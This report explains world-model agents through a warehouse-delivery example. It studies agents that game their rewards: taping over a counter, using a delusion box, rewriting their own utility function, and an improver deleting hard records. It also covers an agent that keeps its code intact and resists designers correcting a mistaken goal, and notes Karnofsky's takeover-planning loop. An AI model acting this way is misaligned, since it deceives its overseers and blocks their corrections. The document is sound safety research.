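# Utility-maximising agents built on world models, and whether their narrow parts can be dangerous

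## The parts of a world-model agent and what each one maximises

A world-model agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that predicts what each possible action would lead to and takes the one whose predicted outcome scores best. It divides this work among separate parts. The world model predicts what will follow from a situation and an action. The utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The planner searches over actions and picks the one whose predicted outcome has the highest number. Some designs add an improver, which proposes changes to the system's own code or models and keeps those that raise a score.

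World-model agents are built from old ideas. Control engineers have long steered machines with predictive models, and economists have used the rule of maximising average utility since the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about rational choice. The safety concern, which is newer, is that a system that searches widely for ways to raise a score tied to the state of the world may find harmful ones. Extra money, computing power and protection against being switched off would help with almost any goal, so a capable planner might select them as instrumental goals, which it seeks because they help it reach something else.

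That concern applies most directly to the planner. The other parts work on more abstract quantities. Engineers train the world model to lower its prediction error, and an improver may target only a test score or a running time. Such a part is a narrow optimiser, which searches a limited set of candidates (its search space) for those that score best on one quantity (its metric). Whether narrow optimisers can be dangerous, alone or connected to the other parts, depends first on what each one maximises and which candidates it can choose from.

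### Karnofsky's pseudocode

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype, argued by email about the value of research on the safety of future AI. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could work like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, the program would find the best way to reach it, and the user would read the answer and decide what to do. Their published correspondence, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), includes Karnofsky's sketch of such a program in pseudocode (code-like text meant for people to read).

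| Line of the program | What it does |
|---|---|
| `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` | Turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes |
| `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {` | Starts a loop that takes each action on a fixed list in turn |
| `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` | Predicts, from a fixed body of data, what the action would lead to |
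| `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` | Scores the predicted outcome |
| `if ($utility > $leading_utility) { $leading_utility = $utility; $leading_action = $action; }` | Keeps the action if it beats the best one so far |
| `}` | Ends the loop after the last action |
| `report($leading_action);` | Shows the winner to the user, step by step, with predictions for different times and assumptions |

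`prediction_function` is the world model, the loop is the planner, and there is no improver. Karnofsky argued that only the world model would need abilities beyond those of people and computers at the time, since the first line requires only a human understanding of what a speaker wants. The world model was also the function that worried Tallinn. Their dispute depends on what happens inside a very powerful predictor.

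The second line fixes the planner's search space. A planner given a list of driving routes can only choose a driving route, however good its predictions are, whereas one given every message that a computer could send over the internet could choose almost anything. No real program can go through all of such a list, because the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. Ten options at each step give ten billion different ten-step plans. Working planners therefore try a sample of candidates and refine the best ones.

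The program ends by displaying its answer, so a person has to act on it before it affects the world. Tallinn thought a trivial "master" program could take that person's place.

Karnofsky's loop attaches a single predicted outcome to each action. Where outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all possible outcomes *o*.

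The world model supplies P(*o* | *a*), the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*. The utility function supplies U(*o*), the utility of that outcome. The planner looks for the action with the highest total. Because the formula multiplies P by U, a change in either can change which action that is.

### A warehouse agent

Suppose a company uses a world-model agent to send parcels out of a warehouse. The agent's utility function is the number of parcels delivered that day. Its planner compares delivery plans. Its improver rewrites the world model to make it more accurate on held-out data, the records of past days that the engineers kept out of the model's training.

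One morning the planner compares two plans. Plan A sends every van over a bridge that is sometimes closed. It delivers 100 parcels if the bridge is open and none if it is closed. Plan B takes a slower road and delivers 95 parcels for certain. The world model gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of being open, so plan A has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Plan B has an expected utility of 95, so the planner picks it.

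Overnight the improver finds a version of the world model that forecasts the bridge better, and the probability rises to 0.97. Plan A is now worth 97, so the agent sends the vans over the bridge. The utility function, the planner and the list of plans have not changed. The improver has changed what the agent does with the parcels, even though its metric does not involve parcels.

The improver's metric captures little of this. Suppose it measures accuracy by the average squared difference between forecast and result, with 1 for an open bridge and 0 for a closed one. If the bridge is open on 97 days in 100, a constant forecast of 0.90 has an average error of 0.0340 and a forecast of 0.97 has one of 0.0291, so the improver keeps the new version for a gain of 0.0049. Correcting 0.80 to 0.87 on a bridge that is open on 87 days in 100 would have produced the same gain, but plan A would then have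 been worth only 87 parcels and the vans would have stayed on the slow road. The planner switches when the probability passes 0.95, a threshold that comes from the parcel counts of the two plans and is not part of the improver's metric.

The new behaviour is better on average by the company's own measure, with 97 parcels a day against 95, but about one day in 33 has no deliveries. A company that minded empty days more could use a different utility function, such as the square root of the number of parcels. Plan A would then score 0.97 × 10 = 9.70 and plan B about 9.75, so the planner would keep to B after the same correction. The effect of an improvement therefore depends on the utility function as well as the improver.

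| Part | What it maximises or minimises | Search space |
|---|---|---|
| World model, during training | Minimises prediction error on past deliveries | Settings of the model's internal parameters |
| Utility function | Nothing: it scores the outcomes that the planner passes to it | None |
| Planner | Maximises the expected number of parcels | The delivery plans on its list |
| Improver | Maximises accuracy on held-out records | Changes to the world model's code and parameters |

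Three of the four rows contain an optimiser, which is common. Tallinn observed in 2011 that "pretty much every AI system includes sub-functions" with the explicit goal to "maximize X". He was objecting to Karnofsky, who had set apart a class of AI that only reports and does not maximise anything in the world. Tallinn doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the two kinds, since even a system that only answers questions might be maximising the probability that its answers are true. He thought a powerful optimiser would be safe only if it had limited contact with its environment and if the whole system and each subsystem stopped at a good enough value of its metric, though he conceded that maximisers are easier to program. Karnofsky replied that the argument made sense to him only for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

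Tallinn's remark describes software correctly, but as a warning it is incomplete until someone specifies X and the search space. A route finder that minimises travel time picks among roads, however strictly it minimises. The warehouse improver deserves a closer look because its output goes into another part that acts on the world.

### General intelligence and general goal pursuit

A system can have general intelligence without general goal pursuit, or the reverse, though discussions of AI risk often treat the two as the same thing. General intelligence is competence at learning and solving problems across many unrelated domains. General goal pursuit means choosing actions of any available kind for their predicted effect on the world outside the task. Karnofsky's program would have general intelligence if its `prediction_function` were good enough, but it would still only display text and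 maps on a screen.

| | Without general goal pursuit | With general goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow competence | Google Maps, which finds routes and displays them | A warehouse agent that may send emails, spend money and sign contracts to increase deliveries, but whose world model is accurate only about parcels |
| General intelligence | An oracle, which answers questions in any field and takes no other action | A sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world |

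Tallinn took the terms "oracle" and "sovereign" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who placed the "genie", a system that fulfils particular wishes, between them. Tallinn was not convinced that the lower left cell is stable. He suspected that Karnofsky's adviser was either a narrow AI, safe because it fell well below human level in some crucial skill, or an oracle that seemed safe because he and Karnofsky were picturing it working on narrow questions.

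The original warehouse agent belongs with Google Maps in the upper left because its list contains only delivery plans, even though it carries them out without asking anyone. A designer could move it to the right by lengthening its list of actions, and an improver could move it down by making its world model accurate about more domains. Either change can happen without the other. An agent in the upper right would have wide permissions and poor judgement, and would often fail. The usual arguments about catastrophic risk concern agents in the lower right, which the warehouse agent would reach only through both changes.

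### World-model planners since 2022

The best-known current proposal for such an agent comes from Yann LeCun, who made it while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlined it in February, and LeCun's position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), followed in June. The design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A short-term memory stores current and predicted states with their costs. A cost module computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort", and an actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

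The cost module is a utility function with the sign reversed, so the agent minimises cost where Karnofsky's program maximises utility. LeCun divides this module in two. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, cannot be changed by training, and covers things such as damage to the agent and violations of built-in rules. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. The design therefore has several optimisation targets. Training fits the world model to observations and the critic to future values of the intrinsic cost. The actor minimises estimated future cost over sequences of actions, so everything it does depends on the intrinsic cost, which itself optimises nothing.

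For the world model, LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA converts images into lists of numbers that summarise their content. It predicts the next summary rather than every pixel of the next video frame, so it can leave out details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Much of the plan was unresolved in 2022. Meta AI listed training the critic and building the configurator among the unsolved problems, and *VJEPA* (2026) notes that LeCun's multi-level version of the design lacked a concrete training objective or learning algorithm.

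Meta's researchers have since built the middle of the design, a learned world model with a planner on top, and used it to control robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder, which turns images into summaries, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, with a record of the arm's movements but no rewards or task labels. They set the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples several hundred random movements, uses the world model to predict the summary each would produce, and measures how far each prediction is from the photograph's summary. It keeps the closest candidates, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm makes the first movement of the best plan, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

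This system uses the same measure of distance in training and in planning. In training, the procedure adjusts the world model's parameters to reduce the distance between a predicted summary and the summary of what the video showed next. In planning, the program adjusts the arm's movements to reduce the distance between a predicted summary and the summary of the goal photograph. The two optimisers have nearly the same formula, but only planning leads to objects on the table being moved, because it searches over movements rather than parameters.

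Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. It reached a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. The researchers helped the system by trying camera positions by hand until one worked and, for picking and placing, by supplying two intermediate photographs as well as the final one. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, even though the search space was small. A movement consisted of seven numbers for position, orientation and grip, and could shift the hand by at most about 13 centimetres.

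A larger successor does not use intermediate photographs. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a photograph of the final goal, the largest model grasped an object with a real arm in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked and placed it in 27%. The pick-and-place rate is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but the task was harder without intermediate goals.

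For the warehouse question, the comparison between model sizes is more useful than the success rates. On the real arm, Zholus and colleagues kept the planner's settings the same and changed only the world model, much as the warehouse improver does, although here people made the changes. In object-handling tasks, models with 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. In a simulated task of pushing an object towards a target, models began to succeed only once training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Prediction error fell steadily throughout, so here too a smooth gain on the metric came with a sudden change in what the system could do.

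Lower prediction error usually went with better planning, but not always. Among models trained to predict only two steps ahead, smaller ones often beat larger ones at steering the arm around an obstacle. For example, a model with 300 million parameters outscored one with a billion. When the models were trained on predictions ten steps long, the larger ones did better, as expected. Accuracy on held-out data was a good guide to success on the task only when the tested predictions resembled those the planner used.

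These planners also depart from the expected-utility formula. *VJEPA*, which proposes a probabilistic alternative, describes existing JEPA world models as deterministic, meaning that they give one prediction for each course of action, without probabilities, as Karnofsky's loop does. A warehouse agent that predicted only the most likely outcome would score plan A at 100 parcels whether that outcome had a probability of 0.9 or 0.97. It would send the vans over the bridge from the first morning, and the overnight correction would not change its choice.

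Not all current designs keep the parts separate. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a world model together with a policy, a component that proposes actions directly, and the two share an encoder. The system can act on the policy's proposals or plan by scoring sampled actions with its world model. The encoder learns from two metrics at once, the accuracy of predicted states and the match to recorded actions, so a table that gives each part one metric would not describe it.

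## Checking what the utility function refers to

The warehouse agent learns about parcels only through scanners, cameras and messages, so its program can only score a stand-in for the number delivered. The stand-in can be an observation, such as the reading on a counter at the loading gate, or a state of the agent's world model, such as the model's estimate of how many parcels have reached customers. Bill Hibbard wrote in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that scoring the actual environment would be ideal but is impossible, so designers commonly score observations.

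What the utility function refers to affects whether an agent benefits from wireheading. Wireheading means raising a score by interfering with the signal or the scorer, without achieving what the designers meant the score to measure. The name goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected eating to send current through a wire into the pleasure centres of their brains.

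### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a 2011 paper by the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, examines what a very capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers can use it to study what a utility function leads an agent to do when intelligence is not the limit.

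Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each action has two parts. One goes to the environment as usual, and the other is a small program that the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what gives them utility and how they weigh the future.

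| Agent | What earns utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that satisfy a goal written into the utility function | Shows itself the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeker | A correct forecast of the next observation | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
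| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

They worked out how sure the reinforcement learner must be that the box exists before it is certain to use it. Let *P* be that probability and *r* the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box earns at least *P* on average. Leaving it alone earns at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), since a reward can never exceed 1. Using the box is therefore better once *P* > 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure. The agent can raise *P* as high as necessary by exploring.

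The knowledge-seeker behaves differently because the box can only return what the agent has programmed into it, which teaches the agent nothing about the environment behind the box. Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, most of which are not formal proofs.

An agent that can fix its own reward may still have reasons to act on the world, even if its utility function scores only observations. Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code, and studied a special case in which the code can change only into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. In that case, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact, because it already has the maximum reward and only a change of code could take it away. They suggested that a goal-seeker might first find a safe state,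 perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

### Hibbard's model-based utility function

Hibbard's answer was to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from *h*, its history of actions and observations. From the candidate programs it takes the one that best explains this history:

λ(*h*) = the program *q* that maximises P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*).

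P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that program *q* would produce the history *h*, and ρ(*q*) is the probability the agent assigns to *q* before seeing any evidence. Hibbard set ρ(*q*) to 2^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves this probability and shorter explanations are favoured.

In the second step, the agent scores the internal states of the chosen model. If *z* is one possible history of those states, the utility of *h* is

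u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × u*q*(*h*, *z*), summed over all possible *z*.

The agent never observes *z*. It calculates how probable each *z* is, given its past actions and observations, and averages the scores weighted by those probabilities. The history *h* must include the agent's actions, because otherwise the agent could not account for those that interfere with its observations.

Hibbard gave two small examples. In one, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value only at every fourth step, and the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. It sees the variable through a channel that it can overwrite, which is a simple delusion box. If it watches the channel, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the channel, it has to guess and averages 0.5, so it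 leaves the channel alone. In the other example, the agent must infer a variable that it never sees directly, and it avoids tampering for the same reason.

The proposal depends on several assumptions:

- **Prior knowledge.** The designer must know something about the environment. For chess, a programmer can write the whole model in advance, and for an entirely unknown environment Hibbard thought a model-based function impossible. He placed the physical world between the two.
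- **Matching.** The utility function starts as a description, such as a text or a set of images, and an algorithm must find the structure in the learned model that fits it. If nothing fits, the agent fails or goes on learning.
- **An accurate model.** The agent follows a separate training objective until its model is good enough, and only then switches to its mature utility function. No known algorithm finds the best program λ(*h*), so practical systems would have to approximate it.

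Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. He also noted that his argument for why an agent would keep its sensors clear does not apply in a fully predictable environment, because an agent with an accurate model gains nothing there from further observation. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), restates the proposal with the same two steps.

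### Covering the warehouse counter

Suppose the warehouse counter uses a light beam across the loading gate, and the company has added "put tape over the sensor" to the agent's list of actions, perhaps as part of a maintenance routine. The agent's world model correctly predicts that on a quiet day it can deliver 40 parcels, and the counter will read 40. It also correctly predicts that if the agent tapes over the sensor instead, the counter will read 100 and no parcels will leave.

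| What the utility function scores | Deliver | Cover the counter | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations (the counter's reading) | 40 | 100 | Cover the counter |
| States of the world model (the estimated number of parcels delivered) | 40 | 0 | Deliver |
| The world (the parcels themselves) | 40 | 0 | Deliver, though nobody can build this function |

Every row uses the same planner and predictions. The first function rewards the tape because its output depends only on the reading, which is 100. The second receives a predicted state that includes the tape, the false reading and the full shelves, but it counts only the parcels.

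The second row depends on what the world model has learned about tape. If the model assigns probability *p* to 100 parcels really having left when a covered counter reads 100, Hibbard's formula averages over the genuine and false readings, giving covering the counter a utility of 100*p*. This exceeds 40 when *p* is above 0.4. A model that has learned only "parcels delivered equals the counter's reading" would put *p* at 1, so the agent would cover the counter even though its utility function scores model states.

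The improver may do little to correct this. If nobody covered the counter on the days in its held-out records, a model that separates parcels from readings predicts those records no better than one that treats the two as the same. Hibbard's preference for short programs favours the second model, which is simpler. In his example, the agent learns the difference by experimenting. It overwrites the channel for a step or two, stops, and finds that the old value has returned, so something outside the channel must have stored it. A warehouse agent would need similar evidence, such as records from days when the sensor was covered and someone counted the parcels by hand.

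### When the agent can change its utility function

An agent with access to its own code can also get a high score by replacing its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concluded that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. They compared three ways of valuing the future, all of which add up expected utility over time and give later steps less weight. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An "ignorant" agent uses its current function but assumes that its behaviour will not change. A "realistic" agent uses its current function and predicts how its altered self would behave.

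Suppose the warehouse agent can replace its utility function tonight with one that returns 100 for every outcome. If it keeps its current function, it will deliver 40 parcels tomorrow. After the change, every outcome would score the same, so the agent would have no reason to send out the vans. Suppose it would then deliver none.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
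|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 40 | 100, by tomorrow's function | Replace |
| Ignorant | 40 | 40, since it expects the usual deliveries | Either |
| Realistic | 40 | 0, since it expects no deliveries | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the failure with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 for every situation. A hedonistic agent submits it, and its only remaining goal is then that nobody changes the function back. A realistic agent would not submit it, because its future self would win fewer games. An ignorant agent breaks the condition differently, because it scores the future correctly but does not account for how a change to itself would affect its behaviour. It might therefore damage its own circuits by accident.

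Foresight also matters when someone else makes the change. In the discussion under Anja Heinisch's post *Universal agents and utility functions*, a commenter described an agent that chooses A or B twice. Its original utility function assigns 10 to the pair of choices AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB. Between the choices, a program swaps the values of AA and AB. An agent that ignores the change picks A, expecting to pick A again. After the change it picks B instead, which gives it −1 under the original function. An agent that foresees the change picks B both times and gets 1.

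Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent of the realistic kind need not modify itself if it changes only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues later removed that condition. They proved that if the agent's initial way of choosing actions is optimal, every later version it actually adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and what they do.

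The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that their realistic chess player might still alter the chessboard program to report wins. By the same reasoning, a realistic warehouse agent with a utility function over counter readings would refuse to edit the function but would cover the counter. An engineer has to check for both kinds of change.

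"Harmless" also means harmless as measured by the original function. If the designers made a mistake in that function and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the corrected agent would do worse as measured by the current function. This is a drawback of the same property that protects the function from tampering.

### An objection from 2012

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which Karnofsky posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012, criticised a research group that worked on the risks of advanced AI. One commenter objected to how both sides used the word "utility". Economists use it to predict people, who care about real things. In a model-based agent, the commenter argued, utility is a mathematical function of a description, and it refers to real things only because a human reader interprets the description that way. A sufficiently capable system that maximised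 such a function hard enough would therefore end up modifying the function's inputs. The commenter added that nobody knew how to build an agent that maximises utility in the economists' sense, and that it might be impossible.

The point about interpretation is correct about the code, and Hibbard accepted it, noting that the variable in his utility function belongs to the agent's model and not to the environment. In the warehouse program, "parcels delivered" is a number in memory that tracks real parcels only if training has made it do so. In *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, mlogan observed that writing a utility function for a closed formal system is much easier. A programmer can define a win at Go exactly, but a request for coffee involves things that the program has to recognise.

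However, the agent will not necessarily tamper with the inputs, because Karnofsky's 2011 loop calls the utility function on each predicted outcome before the program acts. Suppose one possible action is to overwrite the memory that holds the parcel count. The world model predicts a computer with a false number in its memory and a warehouse full of undelivered parcels. The current function returns 0 for that prediction because no parcels have been delivered. The false number would raise the score only if the planner ranked actions by what the function will return after the tampering. A hedonistic agent ranks them this way, and an agent that scores observations has a similar incentive, so the objection applies to both designs.

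Hibbard made much the same reply in a note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). He wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts from his model of the world that addiction would change his motives and damage his health and relationships, which he cares about now. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2015) likewise thought capable agents might avoid wireheading because their current values count against it, but he called the argument speculative and said experience with real AI systems could prove it wrong.

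Another commenter on Heinisch's post raised a difficulty that these replies do not resolve. A machine has only its sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility, so its model may contain mistakes that no past observation has exposed. Hibbard accepts in his note that the model must be accurate, but he treats inaccuracy as a simpler kind of failure, like that of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

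That example leaves out the effect of the search. Suppose the warehouse model wrongly gives a random one in 100 plans a score of 100 when they would deliver nothing. The best correctly scored plan gets 40. A planner that compares ten plans has about a 10% chance of encountering a wrongly scored one, while a planner that compares 1,000 is almost certain to. Either planner will choose such a plan if it encounters one, because that plan has the highest score. Nothing in this planner aims at deception or tampering, yet a stronger search makes the bad result more likely. The commenter was therefore right that hard maximisation can lead to high scores without delivered parcels, although in a model-based agent this happens through errors in the model.

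### When the model changes its concepts

A world model that keeps learning may also stop using the concepts in which its designers wrote the utility function. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things a model treats as existing. In his paper, Hibbard expected agents in the physical world to keep learning, and he noted that the match between the description in the utility function and the structure in the model may change as they learn.

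Suppose the warehouse's old model has a single variable for each parcel, which becomes true when a driver drops it off. The improver finds a more accurate model that tracks whether each parcel is in a van, on a doorstep or in the customer's hands. The new model has no variable that means "delivered", so the matching algorithm has to choose between "on a doorstep" and "in the customer's hands", and the planner's choice depends on which it picks.

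| Plan | Parcels left at an address or handed over | Parcels in customers' hands |
|---|---|---|
| Leave parcels on doorsteps, where thieves take some | 100 | 80 |
| Hand parcels over in person | 85 | 85 |

The agent leaves parcels on doorsteps if "delivered" comes to mean the first column, and hands them over in person if it comes to mean the second. Both readings use the same model with the same accuracy, so the improver's metric scores them equally. In the bridge example, the improver changed only the probability of an outcome, not how outcomes were scored. Here it has changed what the agent is trying to achieve, though neither the improver nor the planner selected the new goal.

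The results on self-modification offer little protection against this. Hibbard's proof covers changes that an agent evaluates by looking forward with its existing model. He explained that an agent cannot judge a more accurate model that way and has to learn it by looking back over its history, so the proof does not cover model updates. Even if an agent refused every edit to its utility function, a model update could still change what the function refers to.

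### Learned utility functions

So far, this report has assumed that people write the description of the goal. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that real systems will learn their utility functions instead. Current world models make that plausible, since many represent a scene as a long list of unlabelled numbers, and an engineer cannot write "parcels delivered" in terms of such a list. It would be more practical to collect labelled examples of successful and failed deliveries and train a network to score the corresponding states.

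LeCun's 2022 design includes a learned part of this kind, the critic, which predicts future values of a hard-wired cost. The V-JEPA 2 robot arm goes further in one respect, because its planner uses learned summaries to compare predictions with the goal photograph. The photograph can still be used after retraining, since the program can summarise it again with the new encoder. But the score depends on what the camera would see, so a printed copy of the photograph in front of the lens would score almost perfectly even if the cup had not moved. The arm's planner is unlikely to find that trick because it searches only over short movements of the hand.

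Learning the utility function from labelled examples solves part of Hibbard's matching problem, because nobody has to write the description by hand, but it makes the goal harder to check. If every photograph labelled "delivered" shows a box on a porch, the trained network may assign the highest utility to an empty box on a porch. Reading the code would not reveal this, so an engineer would have to test the network on cases where there is a box but no delivery, or a delivery but no box. The utility function is also no longer the one part that involves no optimisation, because a training procedure adjusts it to lower its error on the labelled examples.

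Some proposals keep the utility function uncertain. Hibbard's paper describes one by Daniel Dewey, in which an agent assigns probabilities to a pool of possible utility functions based on what it has observed. New evidence can then correct an early mistake about the goal. Everitt and colleagues warned, however, that if learning works by replacing the agent's initial utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because every replacement is a loss according to its current function.

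### Which parts can have goals about the world

An engineer can check whether the score used by each part of the warehouse agent includes a term that refers to parcels. The planner's score does if its utility function is defined over states of the world model and those states correspond reliably to real parcels. If the function is defined over counter readings, the planner's goal is only about the counter at the loading gate, but it may still act in the world to control that counter.

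The world model is trained to minimise a score that compares its forecasts with past records. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker has a similar metric, but its actions affect the observations it will have to forecast, so it uses the delusion box to make those observations easy to predict. Training the warehouse model adjusts only its parameters, which cannot change a record of last week's deliveries. A goal of accurate prediction becomes a goal about the world only when the part pursuing it can affect what it will have to predict.

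The improver's score is also a comparison with records and has no term for parcels. If the improver could edit the record files, the highest-scoring change might be to delete the records of difficult days. That would be wireheading by a narrow part, as when an automated improvement system games its test score, and its target would be a file. By design, only the planner can have a goal about parcels, unless training has produced an inner optimiser in one of the learned parts with an objective that is not in that part's metric.

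## Checking whether self-improvement can be measured without the world

The warehouse improver needs only old records to score its changes. Whether every improver can score its changes this way depends on what counts as an improvement. An improver can make a system cheaper to run, raise its score on a fixed set of tasks, or make it more competent in general.

### Three kinds of improvement

| Improvement | Metric | What the improver needs | How well people can check it |
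|---|---|---|---|
| The same outputs at lower cost | Running time, memory or energy, as long as the outputs stay the same | Knowledge of the program and the computer | Exactly, by a proof or by trying every input |
| A higher score on fixed tasks | The score | A supply of candidate changes and access to the test | Anyone can recompute the score, but it can rise through luck or through a flaw in the test |
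| Greater general competence | No complete one is known | A way to judge performance on tasks that nobody has listed | Only in part, by sampling tasks |

Suppose the improver rewrites the warehouse's route program to run in half the time. If the program can receive only 1,000 different inputs, an engineer can run both versions on all of them and compare the routes. If there are too many inputs to try, the engineer needs a proof that the versions always agree. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, but an improver can limit itself to rewrites it can prove equivalent. With either method, the improver needs no facts about roads or customers. Its metric refers to only one part of the world, the computer, and it can avoid even that by counting arithmetic operations instead of seconds.

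A score on fixed tasks needs more information from the world, but only once, when somebody collects the tasks. After that, the improver can work in isolation. Automated machine-learning tools already do this when they try out many model types and settings on held-out data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) counts these tools as a limited form of self-modification in which the surrounding framework stays fixed. The score covers only the tasks on the list, so a warehouse model that has memorised the answers for 400 past days would get full marks but might forecast tomorrow badly.

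General competence includes performance on tasks that did not exist when the designers built the system. Two systems can score the same on every listed task and differ on all the others, so no finite list of tasks can show which is more capable. In 2011, Karnofsky's main argument against self-improving AI started from this difficulty.

### Karnofsky and Tallinn on judging a change

Tallinn thought that developers would find it easier to start a cycle of self-improvement than to write a very capable AI themselves. In an email of 15 May 2011, published in Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky disagreed in four steps:

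1. A program that rewrites itself needs some way to score each possible change.
2. Where people fully understand the rules, as in chess, a program can play simulated games and keep the changes that win more of them.
3. The equivalent test for general intelligence would be a perfect simulation of the entire real world, which seemed infeasible to him.
4. The alternative is to work out formally what general intelligence consists of. But people who understood that could write the AI directly and run it on better hardware than a brain, so they would not need it to improve itself.

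He added that even in chess, most superhuman programs had come from people writing the right algorithm, and few had learned the game from its rules.

Tallinn replied two days later that developers could use early versions of an AI to help build later ones, just as they use a compiler to compile its own code. (A compiler translates code into instructions for a machine.) He expected this to work well because machines and people have different strengths. Karnofsky accepted that developers would build and use such tools, but he considered this people and computers working together. He did not see how a program less intelligent than a person could modify itself, alone, until it was more intelligent. The compiler example supports his distinction, because the programmers decide what a better compiler is. An improver that works with people therefore doesn't need a metric for general competence, at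 least while they can judge its proposals.

In June Tallinn argued that human thinking leaves plenty of room for improvement because it evolved recently, runs on unsuitable materials, and was shaped by natural selection, which favoured the survival of genes over clear thought. He added that an AI with a different kind of mind could do things that people cannot, such as follow extremely long chains of inference. Karnofsky answered that evolution had had millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which the AI would lack. He ended up thinking there was a substantial probability that an AI could improve its own prediction algorithm, and also a substantial probability that it could not, at least efficiently.

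Tallinn's reasons make it likely that algorithms better than the human one exist, but they don't show how an AI trying to improve itself would recognise one. Karnofsky had already raised this doubt in May, when he wrote that an AI might be able to cure every disease and still be unable to make changes "that it knows are improvements for general intelligence".

In the same email he describes a self-improvement loop of his own, which shows how hard the recognition problem is. An unscrupulous owner has the program modify its `prediction_function` and then calculate a plan for taking over the world. If the plan is fast enough and the program's confidence in it is high enough, the loop ends and the owner sees the plan. Otherwise the program modifies the function again. The newly modified function produces the confidence value, so a change that makes the function overconfident would end the loop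 as readily as one that makes it more accurate. The owner would need a separate test to distinguish the two kinds of change.

### Which of Karnofsky's premises have weakened

His claim about chess stopped being true in 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and became stronger than the best conventional chess program by playing against itself. This result agrees with his second step, since the rules of chess are fully known, but it removes the historical evidence that people usually have to write the winning algorithm.

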